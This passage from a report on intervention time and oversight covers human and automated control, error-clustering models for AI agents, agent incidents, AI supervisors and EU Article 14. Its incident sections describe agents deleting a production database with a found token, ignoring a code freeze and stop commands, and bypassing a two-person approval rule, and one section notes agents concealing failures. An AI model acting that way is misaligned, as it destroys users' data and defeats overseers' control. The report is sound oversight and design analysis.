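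The experiments that Inagaki reviews give mixed evidence on whether people or the computer should decide when to switch control. In one, people managed a set of resources more efficiently if they could choose when to hand a second task to the automation. In another, leaving the choice to the computer worked better if people's workload could change suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. These were laboratory tasks, but sudden changes and tiredness are common in real emergencies, which is a reason to let the machine start the switch when time is short.

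The machine then needs a trigger. It could respond to a defined event, such as an engine alert at a certain speed. It could also measure the person's workload, for instance from their heart rate, or predict it from a model of human performance. Inagaki notes that measurements come after the person needed help. A defined event is therefore the most practical trigger for a failure that lasts seconds, even though it doesn't account for how busy a particular operator is.

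People can also decide who will have authority before the danger arises. The Aegis air-defence system on warships has a fully manual mode, a mode that automates the engagement but requires an operator to press the fire button, and a mode that defends the ship without human intervention. The last is for attacks that leave an operator too little time to complete the necessary actions.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used a computer simulation of the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor to compare three kinds of automation. The first waited for the operator's approval, the second acted unless the operator vetoed it, and the third acted first and reported afterwards. The second gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, while the third put the least mental load on the operator, so the best choice depended on which of these the designer wanted to minimise.

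People may not accept a machine that takes authority from them, even for good reasons. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered such machines necessary for safety but were unsure whether people would accept them, so they analysed participants' ratings of how far they trusted one. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) then studied trust and self-confidence in managing faults when time is critical. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites the 2000 paper among the studies which found that people's trust rises after the automation succeeds and falls after it fails.

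Failures affect trust much more than successes do, according to the same review. It describes an influential experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and let them set each pump and the heater to manual or automatic. They introduced pump faults in only two trials to see how trust would change.

With the figures in the expected-loss comparison, protection would stop about two healthy operations for every failure it caught, so an operator would see it act wrongly two times out of three. If each false stop lowers trust more than a rescue restores it, the operator may eventually switch the protection off. The cost of a false activation then includes some of the accidents that follow, so the $50,000 figure may be too low.

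### When errors lead to more errors

Near V1, authority should move to the machine as time runs out. In slower work, such as a programming project, a person may instead need to take control from the machine as errors accumulate. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of that choice for AI agents.

The model has two regimes. In the human-directed regime, a person makes the decision with the AI's help and chooses how much effort to spend checking the AI. In the autonomous regime, the AI decides and only a small automatic safeguard remains. The person is more reliable but costs more.

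Errors come in two kinds. An agent can believe or report something false about the project, or it can attempt an action that won't work. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location about five minutes in. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected a file that contained the step. Yan and colleagues assume that errors of either kind make further errors of both kinds more likely for a while. In simplified form,

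error rate = baseline + (1 − e) × memory of past errors

where e is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. The memory jumps whenever an error occurs and then fades. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process, and they also use such processes to describe earthquakes, which set off aftershocks.

In the simulations, the baseline is 0.6 errors per unit of time. If recent errors add another 0.4, the rate without checking is 1.0. A checking effort of 0.9 lowers the rate to 0.64. Checking can't push it below 0.6, because in this model checking only keeps old errors from causing new ones. Checking is therefore most useful just after an error.

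Yan and colleagues trained a control policy by trial and error in a simulator. In their example simulated run, the policy becomes more likely to hand control to the person after errors during autonomous work. While the person is in charge and no new errors appear, it reduces the checking and becomes more likely to hand control back. A project that looks healthy again after a recent cluster of errors may still need more supervision than another project of equal quality.

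The policy scored better than either fixed arrangement on a measure that combines the quality of the work with costs and risk. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control. The runs that started with the AI show that how much human control the policy used depended heavily on the assumptions.

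| Assumption | Share of time under human control |
| --- | --- |
| Past errors have half their usual effect | 0.9% |
| Standard settings | 46.4% |
| Past errors have one and a half times their usual effect | 73.6% |
| Human control has a 25% lower fixed cost | 76.0% |
| Human control has a 25% higher fixed cost | 13.7% |

The policy allows more harm when human control costs more. Raising the fixed cost from the lower value to the higher one increases the share of runs with at least three errors in quick succession from 37% to 57%. The policy is still the best the training could find, but only for someone who accepts that trade between money and errors. A company that uses such a model has to set the cost of an error as carefully as the cost of an employee.

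### What the delegation model's data support

To test whether errors cluster, Yan and colleagues analysed 163 recorded sessions of coding agents in five software projects. They fitted their models to some of the sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. A model that took past errors into account predicted when errors would occur better than one that used only the context and how long the session had lasted. The gain was 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), roughly equivalent to giving each of the 52 errors a 20% higher probability.

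Only 23 of those 52 errors followed another error in the same session, so the evidence is thinner than the totals suggest. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the gain in predicting the timing was small enough to be due to chance. A separate collection of 950 agent runs, with 270 failures such as malformed commands, also favoured the model with a memory. Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory and the error labels in the coding sessions provisional.

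Errors can cluster because a task is hard, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, even if no error causes the next. A supervisor can treat a recent error as a warning sign in either case. But if the task is simply hard, correcting the first error may do little to prevent the others, and checking would help less than the model assumes. The recorded sessions can't settle this, because the researchers built the effects of more checking and human takeover into the simulator instead of using the sessions to test them.

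The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every error as it occurs. In practice, a supervisor may recognise a false claim only when later evidence contradicts it, and by then the agent may have built on it. Yan and colleagues expect such delays to let errors accumulate, which might make continuous supervision more valuable.

### The cost of switching roles

Every change of control takes time and attention, so a system that switches whenever one side looks slightly better will do worse than one that waits for a clear advantage. Yan and colleagues include a fee of 0.20 units for each switch and a penalty for being too eager to switch. If the current arrangement is worth V₁ for the rest of the project and the other is worth V₂, a controller with full information should choose the switching rate

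ν = (V₂ − V₁ − 0.20) / 0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4 per unit of time. If the advantage is less than the fee, the controller leaves things as they are. With an advantage of 0.26 it switches after five units of time on average, and with an advantage of 0.50 after one.

Because the penalty for switching applies in both directions, whoever has control, the person or the automation, should keep it unless the other would do better by more than 0.20. A home thermostat similarly leaves a small gap between the temperatures at which it turns the heating on and off, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping.

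A high fee makes the initial choice of controller more important. When Yan and colleagues raised the fee from half to twice its standard value, the share of time spent under human control rose from 58% to 82% for projects that started under human control. For projects that started under AI control, that share fell slightly, from 45% to 43%.

This switching rule can't serve as an emergency stop. At the maximum rate, the average wait is a quarter of a time unit, and the simulated project lasts eight units. If the units were hours, the switch would take 15 minutes on average, and longer than that in 37% of cases. Yan and colleagues state that critical incidents may need an immediate override that their model doesn't include.

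Experiments with people also show that frequent switching can be harmful. Inagaki describes one in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Another experiment found no such harm on a flight-management task, and found faster reactions on a tactical task. A designer can limit switching by setting a minimum time between changes. That minimum must not stop the machine from acting in an emergency, so it should apply mainly to handing control back to the person.

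Each handover can also cause misunderstanding. In January 1992, the pilots of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was following an instruction to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed. The displays contained clues that the descent was far too steep, but the pilots would have had to read them carefully to notice. A handover therefore has to make clear who is in control and what the new controller is trying to do, and the person needs time to check both.

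## Software agents: actions finished before the user can stop them

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot needs time to find out what it was doing. The user of an AI agent with access to a company's servers may not have that time, because a single command can do all the damage.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In spring 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups stored with it.

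The agent could do this because it found an access token on a developer's machine. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that the token was issued for managing web domains but also allowed the deletion of production data. Railway, which hosted the database, wrote in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account.

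Once the agent had the token, there was also no safeguard to stop it from deleting the data. A person who deleted a database's storage volume on Railway's website had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to undo it, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. The agent instead used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, where a deletion took effect immediately. Omitting the safeguards there is reasonable as long as programs delete only what somebody has told them to delete.

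The backups should have limited the damage, but the same command deleted them. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost data in April 2026, that deletions through the API were permanent. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, but Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered its data.

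A developer who noticed the command and shut down the agent at once would probably not have saved the database, because the agent had already sent the whole instruction to Railway's servers in one request. Nine seconds would be enough for most of the drivers in the take-over experiments to take control, but the developer's chance to intervene ended when the agent sent that request. Until then, the only visible sign of trouble may have been the agent looking through files for a token, which is easy to mistake for ordinary work.

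### Stop commands that had no effect

Another user had time to intervene but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Wang and colleagues describe how a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to delete her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

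The PocketOS agent did all its damage with one command, whereas each of these emails had its own intervention window. An earlier stop would have saved some of them. If the agent deleted two emails a second, for example, a stop button that worked within five seconds would have limited the loss to ten, while one that took 100 seconds would have let it delete 200. The director noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, but her response time was too long because her action was slow to take effect.

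She sent her commands to stop through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, so they worked only if the agent obeyed them. In the cases Wang and colleagues collected, people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for instance through a second device or an administrator. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to the mailbox or end its program, whether or not the agent complies.

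### 695 recorded incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what forms such failures take and how they change as agents do more on their own. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, totaling 3,754 records, for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it, which left 695.

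They then sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident could belong to several. They also coded how independently the agent was working. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning that a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot. It was high in 242, where the agent made and carried out decisions itself while the person only delegated, approved or observed. Three of the failure types directly concern how much time a person has to intervene.

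| Type of failure | Incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Somebody tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but did not regain control | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| Nobody could undo the action or put things right | 42 | 20 | 22 |

The first row includes the PocketOS deletion, and the second includes the inbox case. In many of the second row's low-autonomy cases, a chatbot continued unwanted behaviour after the user objected.

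Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover only failures that became public and do not show how often agents fail. Journalists are more likely to report severe cases, and companies can keep quiet about the ones they catch themselves. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

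The definition of high autonomy explains part of the pattern in the first row, so the row doesn't prove that autonomy takes away the time to intervene. An agent counts as highly autonomous when it acts without a person at every step. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so they involve different products as well as more autonomy. The coding groups agents whose users approve a plan with agents whose users only read a summary afterwards, so the study can't show whether approval would have helped.

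### Approving, vetoing, working in small steps and setting limits

The human roles seen in driving and aviation take different forms when a software agent acts by running commands. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a list of 3,000 customers, and the agent wrongly treats people at the same address as one person.

An approval step gives the user as much time as they need to notice two sisters on the list of intended deletions. But Wang and colleagues found several ways approval can fail. The one operation that matters may not require it. At a financial firm, a request worded as routine administration induced an agent to export 45,000 customer records, and nobody had to approve the export. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check its actions. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed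 a rule that two people must approve changes, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

A one-hour veto period gives a user plenty of time to object after reading the announcement, but a user in a meeting may not see it in time. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who used a trading agent's control panel to queue instructions for the agent. Nobody saw the queue until the agent had transferred about $106,200 in cryptocurrency.

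Joint work in small steps comes closest to shared control. The agent removes 50 customers, the user checks the result, and they correct the rule before the next 50. The user doesn't have to foresee the problem with shared addresses, because it will probably show up in an early batch, and at most 50 records are at risk at a time. But the user needs to see what the agent is doing. In another recorded case, an agent tidied a desktop without showing which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

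Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes further interventions between detailed control and an emergency stop. For example, a driver could pause an automatic parking manoeuvre while children walk past, steer for a moment, or make the car keep a greater distance from a tree. The automation takes over again after each intervention, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. With the customer list, the user could pause the agent, keep one of the sisters on the list, or tell the agent to ignore addresses for this list only.

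Wang and colleagues noticed that the products in their incidents mostly lacked such intermediate controls, so users could hand over authority but had few ways to limit it. However, pausing helps only if the task can be stopped partway through, which isn't possible with a command that deletes all the duplicates at once.

The fourth option is to delegate the whole job within limits. The agent may mark customers as duplicates, but its account has no permission to delete them. Nobody has to watch it work, because the worst it can do is mark the wrong customers.

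The system has to enforce the limit, though. In July 2025, the founder Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software platform. He had declared a freeze on code and actions, but the agent changed the live system and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent could still delete data. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a missing permission would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided.

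Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence on agents published up to August 2026. They found more convincing evidence that agents can do a growing range of things than that they complete tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authority. They recommend widening an agent's scope only where evidence supports bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and suitable human control, along with a record of where information and actions came from. They offer this as a rule of thumb and don't claim to have tested it.

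### Approval fatigue and fading skill

People may not use the time an approval step gives them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, the user would spend 100 minutes a day on checking. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user would see one every five working days on average, and approving every request without reading it would be correct 99.9% of the time.

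Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents. Users who hand over their work have fewer chances to look for evidence and question conclusions, and beginners may never learn the work well enough to check it. In a study the paper cites, some experienced developers also took shortcuts, trusting an agent's plan to show what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Plans can be unreliable because agents sometimes conceal failures or give reasons that don't match what drove their actions.

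Fatigue could affect how future agents behave. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training rewards confident, oversimplified summaries. Those summaries make careful checking less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

They propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them.

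| Kind of remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Friction at the moment of decision | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
| Fewer and better requests | The agent presents a finished unit of work with all its changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of the checking | The company looks for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
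| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading |
| Workload | Reviewers take compulsory breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks |
| Choice of reviewer | The reviewer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving and has no output target that discourages scrutiny |

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure m, the chance that a supervisor misses a failure, which is otherwise very hard to know. The estimate is rough, though. If a reviewer misses 6 of 20 planted errors, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse, and that people may learn to do well on the measurements instead of the job.

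Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation and decision aids, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them together on agents. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If a company adds friction to every request, its employees may therefore look for ways around it.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but the evidence that the decline in skill will last is still thin, since it includes self-reports and an initial study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but a clearer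 explanation won't help somebody too tired to read it. They answer the argument that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by noting that nobody has yet demonstrated such AI.

The case for asking users less often is strong even if the worries about skill are exaggerated. If only five of an agent's 200 daily actions are irreversible, a user can check those five carefully in two and a half minutes. The company then has to make sure that the other 195 are reversible.

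### Narrow permissions, staging, delay and undo

A company can often change how much time its users have to intervene, even though it can't make them react much faster. On a road, the distance to the obstacle largely determines this time. In software, the designer can decide when an action takes effect and for how long somebody can reverse it.

| Measure | What would have happened at PocketOS | What can defeat it |
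| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permission | Railway's servers refuse the deletion | A more powerful token within the agent's reach |
| Staging | The deletion waits in a list of changes until somebody applies them | A user who applies the list without reading it |
| Delayed execution | The database keeps running until the delay ends | Nobody looking at the queue |
| Undo | The database goes down, but somebody can restore it | Effects outside the system, or an agent that can also erase the stored copy |

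Narrow permissions prevent an agent from starting a harmful action, so it no longer matters how long the user has to intervene. They fail if the agent can reach a token with broader permissions, as it could at PocketOS. Tokens that expire quickly reduce that risk. According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway has introduced a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to consent to specific permissions.

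Staging in effect requires a person to approve an action, while delay gives them time to veto it. Staging is therefore safer for deletions, which can usually wait. Delay suits routine changes that would pile up if each needed approval. Some actions are too urgent for either method. For example, an agent that discovers a stolen password should disable it at once, since a two-day wait would help the thief.

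After the incident, Railway made data deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as data deleted on the website already was. It also delays the deletion of backups. Users previously had only seconds to intervene, and the longer window doesn't require them to be quicker or more attentive. They still have an outage until they restore the database, but they don't lose the data.

A 48-hour window only helps if somebody notices the loss in time. The loss of a live database is obvious within minutes because customers start to complain. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to identify its own agents as the likely source of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

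Undo also works only if the action preserves what is needed to reverse it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told to clear one project's temporary files but deleted the contents of an entire drive, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Another agent, trying out a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The stranger had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. Sent emails and exported customer records can't be recalled either, so a company that lets its agent take such actions should require approval or a delay before they go through.

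### AI models as live supervisors

AI models can read an agent's work faster than people can and don't get tired, so a company might have one check every action before it happens. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well this works when agents make honest mistakes. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, on tasks such as calculating compensation for late deliveries. To get the amount right, an agent had to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim by the customer.

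The researchers recorded 87 runs, 62 failures and 25 successes, and had another AI model supervise each one. Before any irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw everything that had happened so far and could either let the action proceed or replace it with one of its own. It could intervene only once per run, couldn't send the agent advice and wasn't told how the run would end.

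To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. They included the second set of runs because the agent might have recovered by itself. The effect is the difference between the two success rates.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success on failing runs | Successful runs with an intervention |
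| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best of them raised the success rate by less than 50 percentage points. Deciding when to intervene and what to do was harder than recognising that something was wrong.

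GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest live supervisor, but it gained 45.2 points, 14.5 more than it did live, when Canale and Soulis showed it the same failed runs afterwards and asked for one correction. During live runs it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two. A company therefore shouldn't choose a supervisor only by how well it explains past failures.

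Unnecessary interventions did almost no harm, partly because Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that the agent completed in at least 80% of replays, and such robust runs are hard to spoil. They also tested only one simulated workplace, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the ranking of supervisors might change in other workplaces or with other models.

The agents also waited during each of the supervisor's checks, so this was an approval step with an AI model in place of a person. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced an average of 8,660 tokens (words or parts of words) per check and made about nine checks per run. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the checks would add 13 minutes to each run. Each check would take almost a minute and a half, which is acceptable for a refund but too slow to stop a falling load.

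In *Body and Soul* (2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra supervise a simulated household robot whose own control model turned camera images and instructions into movements. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra first reworded the instruction, and if that failed, it could briefly take over the arm. The researchers ran each of 200 scenes with and without the supervisor.

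| | Robot succeeded alone | Robot failed alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded with the supervisor | 104 | 37 |
| Failed with the supervisor | 11 | 48 |

Supervision raised the number of successes from 115 to 141. The robot completed 37 tasks that it had failed alone, but failed at 11 that it had completed alone. The supervisor had taken over the arm in nine of those 11 failures. This doesn't prove that the take-overs caused the failures, because they usually came after something had already gone wrong, and the supervisor also took over in 15 of the 37 new successes. The supervisor wasn't responsible for all 37, either. In ten of them it neither changed the instruction nor took over, and the robot also completed nine of those ten scenes when a simple program just repeated the original instruction.

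Whether a supervisor helps overall depends on how good the machine already is. Let b be the machine's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision, and s the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then

success with supervision = b r + (1 − b) s

In this experiment, b was 57.5%, r was 90.4% and s was 43.5%, which gives a success rate of 70.5% under supervision. If r and s stayed the same, a robot that succeeded 95% of the time alone would drop to 88% under supervision, because there would be many successes to lose and few failures to rescue. Supervision would break even for a robot that succeeded about 82% of the time alone.

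The two shares can change, however. On the simplest tasks, the robot succeeded 82% of the time alone, and the supervisor lost only two of its 59 successes while rescuing five failures. With four other robot control models, the supervisor lost one of 59 successes. In 54 of the 58 it preserved, it did not change the instruction or touch the arm, so a supervisor of a reliable machine has to be good at not intervening.

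Holding back from intervening takes time, because the supervisor has to wait to see whether the machine will recover. By default, the supervisor checked the robot after every eight seconds of simulated movement, and the port crane's load would have hit the truck before the first check.

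## Who is responsible when nobody had time to act

Even if neither a person nor an AI supervisor could have stopped the crane's load in time, the truck's owner will want to know who is to blame. The operator is the easiest person to name because they were on duty, had a stop button and pressed it too late.

### Blame for the nearest person

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming that person similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite her work in *Keeping an Eye on AI* when they warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

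The intervention window determines whether it is fair to conclude that an operator who missed a failure wasn't watching. Suppose the operator with a median response time of 2.5 seconds is distracted during one failure in ten and doesn't respond at all to those failures.

| Window | Failures that end in an accident | Accidents with a distracted operator | Accidents that full attention would have prevented |
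| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 71% | 14% | 5% |
| 6 s | 14% | 74% | 71% |

An investigator who suspects inattention will usually be right if the operator had six seconds to intervene. But when operators have only two seconds, they are paying attention in about six out of seven accidents, so punishing inattention more severely would prevent very few of these accidents.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or make it less severe, so it was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. Still, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, whose engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking.

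Aviation has an older version of the problem. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot final authority over its operation. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 commentary by the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett whose title, *Things go wrong and the captain has to handle it*, describes the practical effect. The rule is reasonable as long as the captain can overrule or switch off whatever goes wrong. But a captain can't correct a program's logic in flight, and the Lion Air captain had final authority over an aircraft with software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

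### Reasons for keeping a supervisor anyway

One reason to keep a person in charge is that a machine can't pay compensation or go to prison, so somebody else has to be answerable. Whoever is answerable doesn't have to be at the controls, though. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers standalone software.

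A better reason is that technical safeguards never catch everything. An operator who can't stop a two-second swing may still notice that the crane has misjudged three containers that morning. The danger is that a company treats the operator as a substitute for other protection, as Uber did. In a legal analysis reported by Nannini and colleagues, Fink describes how the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they can't realistically prevent, and how more intense oversight can go together with weaker safeguards elsewhere. A supervisor is worth having for slow failures, provided that the company designs its protection against fast ones without relying on the supervisor.

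Some people make the serious moral claim that certain decisions, above all the decision to kill, should belong to a human. But a person with two seconds to act can do little more than press a button. If the decision needs human judgement, someone has to exercise it earlier, when there is time to think, or nobody should use the machine for that purpose.

Finally, a supervisor reassures the public, but this is the weakest reason to have one because the reassurance may be false. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

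### Control exercised in advance

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for what a weapon did. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system has to respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation, as a crane does if it slows down when somebody walks near the load. Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands both what it can do and what is morally at stake.

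Neither condition requires a person who can intervene at the last moment. A crane whose cable sensor cuts the motor could satisfy both if the engineers who set the sensor's limit understood the danger. Having an operator with a stop button doesn't guarantee that a crane meets either condition.

Researchers who have tried to turn the theory into design requirements add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Flemisch and others express this as an ordering:

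responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. That ability depends on skill, information and time. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability to control it, even if the manual says the driver is in charge.

Suppose the port's manager moves the truck lane closer to the crane to shorten each trip. A swinging load now reaches a truck in two seconds, but the operator still needs five to intervene. Under the ordering, the operator can't be responsible for failing to stop the load. Other people had days or months to think about the decisions they made that could have prevented the collision.

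| Decision before the lift | Who made it | What another decision would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crane may move at full speed near trucks | The engineers who set its limits | A slower load could have left the operator more than five seconds |
| The software may lift without confirmation of the weight | The manufacturer | The crane would have waited for approval |
| The crane has no sensor on the cable | The port company | The load would have stopped by itself |
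| Nobody checks the listed weights before a shift | The manager who plans the staffing | Somebody could have found the error with an hour to spare |

Hiring a second operator to watch the same screen isn't in the table because both operators would have been too late to act.

These people are not automatically to blame. The manager may have asked the manufacturer whether the lane was safe and received a wrong answer. The operator may also be partly responsible, for example for not reporting the same fault the day before. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs a record of who set each limit and what they knew, which is why these design requirements call for companies to log such decisions.

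### What oversight needs to work

Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical way to check whether a supervisor could have done the job. They define human oversight by its purpose, which is to reduce risk sufficiently, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Having somebody on duty is not enough. They list three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening:

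1. The relevant information is available to the overseer, and in time.
2. The overseer can pick it out from everything else on the display.
3. The overseer interprets it correctly.
4. The overseer is able to act, with the necessary permission, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation.
5. An intervention exists that is feasible and addresses the risk.

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could act quickly but did not meet the first condition, because they had no independent information about the aircraft. The crane operator could meet the first four conditions and still fail the fifth, because the only intervention takes too long. The framework lists a short delay between a warning sign and a failure as a limit on what an overseer can do, but it sets no threshold. A designer who uses it should also compare T_H with W.

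Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. A real-time overseer corrects individual actions, a systemic overseer looks for patterns and changes the system, and a compliance overseer enforces laws and contracts. Only real-time oversight is hopeless when there are two seconds to intervene. An engineer who reviews a month of lifts could notice that the crane often gets weights wrong and lower its speed, and a safety officer could take it out of service.

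The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear roles and dependencies. They did not measure whether it reduced harm.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems are products, or safety parts of products, that certain EU safety laws cover, and systems for listed uses such as education, recruitment and the administration of justice.

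According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

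In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products or parts of products.

Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a person must have to intervene, so a company could fit a stop button to a machine with a two-second window and claim to comply. The best argument against that claim is that the article requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". The operator with a median response time of 2.5 seconds would press the button in time for only about one failure in three, and a court or regulator could reasonably conclude that this is not effective oversight.

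Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between designing for oversight and carrying it out. The Act requires the provider to build in oversight measures or specify them for the company that uses the system (the deployer). The deployer has limited duties of its own. It must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the instructions, and suspend it if certain risks arise. In their reading, its general duty to follow the instructions doesn't clearly oblige it to set up a complex oversight arrangement. This is a problem when failures leave little time to intervene, because the deployer decides how many machines each person watches and how close the trucks park.

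Many AI agents will also fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but say that one that writes and deploys code normally triggers other rules. Article 14's oversight duties therefore probably would not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Agents that take irreversible actions

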